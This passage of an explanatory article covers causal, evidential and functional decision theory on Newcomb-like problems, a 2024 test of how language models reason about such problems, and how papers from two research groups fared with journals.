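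CDT may permit worse policies as well, because a policy is acceptable under CDT if no small change would improve it. For example, suppose you and an exact copy each press one of two buttons. You get $1 if you both press left, $10 if you both press right and nothing if you differ. Both pressing left is stable under this test because a slightly higher chance of pressing right mainly makes a mismatch more likely, so you can remain stuck at $1.

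The method also cannot work in some problems where the other agent's behaviour jumps at some value of *p*, because no reasonable beliefs about who you might be will lead CDT to the best policy. By "reasonable", Cooper and colleagues mean that you give some probability to being an exact copy of yourself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. They also assume that separate choices by the same agent are independent once her policy is fixed, and show that they can't drop this assumption.

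Like FDT, the approach places the agent upstream of the prediction, but Cooper and colleagues point out an important difference. An FDT agent supposes that she determines the prediction and her own act together. An agent who may be a simulation determines only one of them, by ordinary causation. She determines the prediction if she is the simulation and the act if she is not. She therefore does not need to suppose that a function returned something it does not return.

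When the predictor relies on brain scans or past behaviour, there is no simulation that the agent could be, so the argument relies more on her beliefs about what she is. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might still identify with the prediction if she believes that what she is depends only on how something behaves. An agent who is sure that a conscious person is not a written prediction will reject this, and CDT will still recommend that she take both boxes.

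### What language models recommend

Predictable programs now exist, and companies run many copies of the same language model. In 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper and three colleagues released a set of questions to test how such models reason about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions have answers that all decision theorists accept, such as what EDT recommends in a given case. Others ask for the model's own view where the theories disagree.

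They tested models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The models' attitudes varied considerably, but a model that favoured EDT on one type of question tended to favour it on others. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers also leaned more towards EDT. This correlation among now-old models does not show that better reasoning leads to EDT, since the texts and training that make a model good at such questions might also shape its opinions.

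Cooper and her co-authors have argued that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. A model that makes mistakes in arithmetic will probably make fewer as it improves, because it can check its answers against a standard it already accepts. But an agent who considers changing her decision theory has to evaluate the change with her current theory. In Adversarial Offer, for example, the buyer understands on Monday that he will lose money on Tuesday, and he pays to avoid it, but if he reaches Tuesday he buys a box anyway. An AI system could therefore become much more capable and still keep the attitude it happened to acquire in training.

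### Comparison with the FDT papers

Both groups published in a leading journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, which ran Levinstein and Soares's paper in 2020 and the wager in 2021. The argument about Adversarial Offer appeared in *The Philosophical Quarterly*. All three papers had academic co-authors, whereas the rejected *Functional Decision Theory* had none. Oesterheld wrote the Adversarial Offer paper with his supervisor. The wager's 2019 working paper, by MacAskill and colleagues, listed affiliations with Oxford, Duke, the Technical University of Berlin and the Forethought Foundation, but not CLR, although CLR presents the paper on its website.

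The papers differ more in what readers must accept at the outset. Yudkowsky and Soares asked them to accept subjunctive dependence and an undefined kind of supposition. Oesterheld and Conitzer used Dutch books, dominance and ratifiability, which decision theorists already knew, and "The Evidentialist's Wager" adapted a debate about moral uncertainty. A causal decision theorist can work through either of these last two papers without first learning a rival theory.

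They were also more careful about what counts as doing badly. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* criticizes Levinstein and Soares for simply asserting that EDT gets Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus right and CDT gets them wrong. It criticizes Joyce for doing the same with the opposite verdict on Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer anticipated this objection when they turned an expected loss into a certain one.

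Schwarz responded to both lines of work and rejected the conclusion each time. Much of his criticism of FDT concerned what the theory meant and which literature its authors had overlooked. He understood the charge in Adversarial Offer without difficulty, and answered it by explaining which form of CDT escapes it.

The groups are not completely separate, because the CLR researchers also read and cited MIRI's work. Oesterheld and Conitzer list Levinstein and Soares's theory among those that avoid the loss, and they mention Yudkowsky and Soares when they discuss choosing whole policies. Cooper and colleagues also cite Yudkowsky's 2010 paper. In each case, MIRI's theories appear as alternatives or precedents, and the main argument does not depend on them.

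Four papers are too few to show why some succeeded. An academic co-author, familiar vocabulary and a narrower claim usually came together, so their effects can't be separated. Criticising an established theory may also be easier for anyone than defending a new one. Journals do not normally announce rejections, so researchers in CLR's circle may have had some that are not publicly known.
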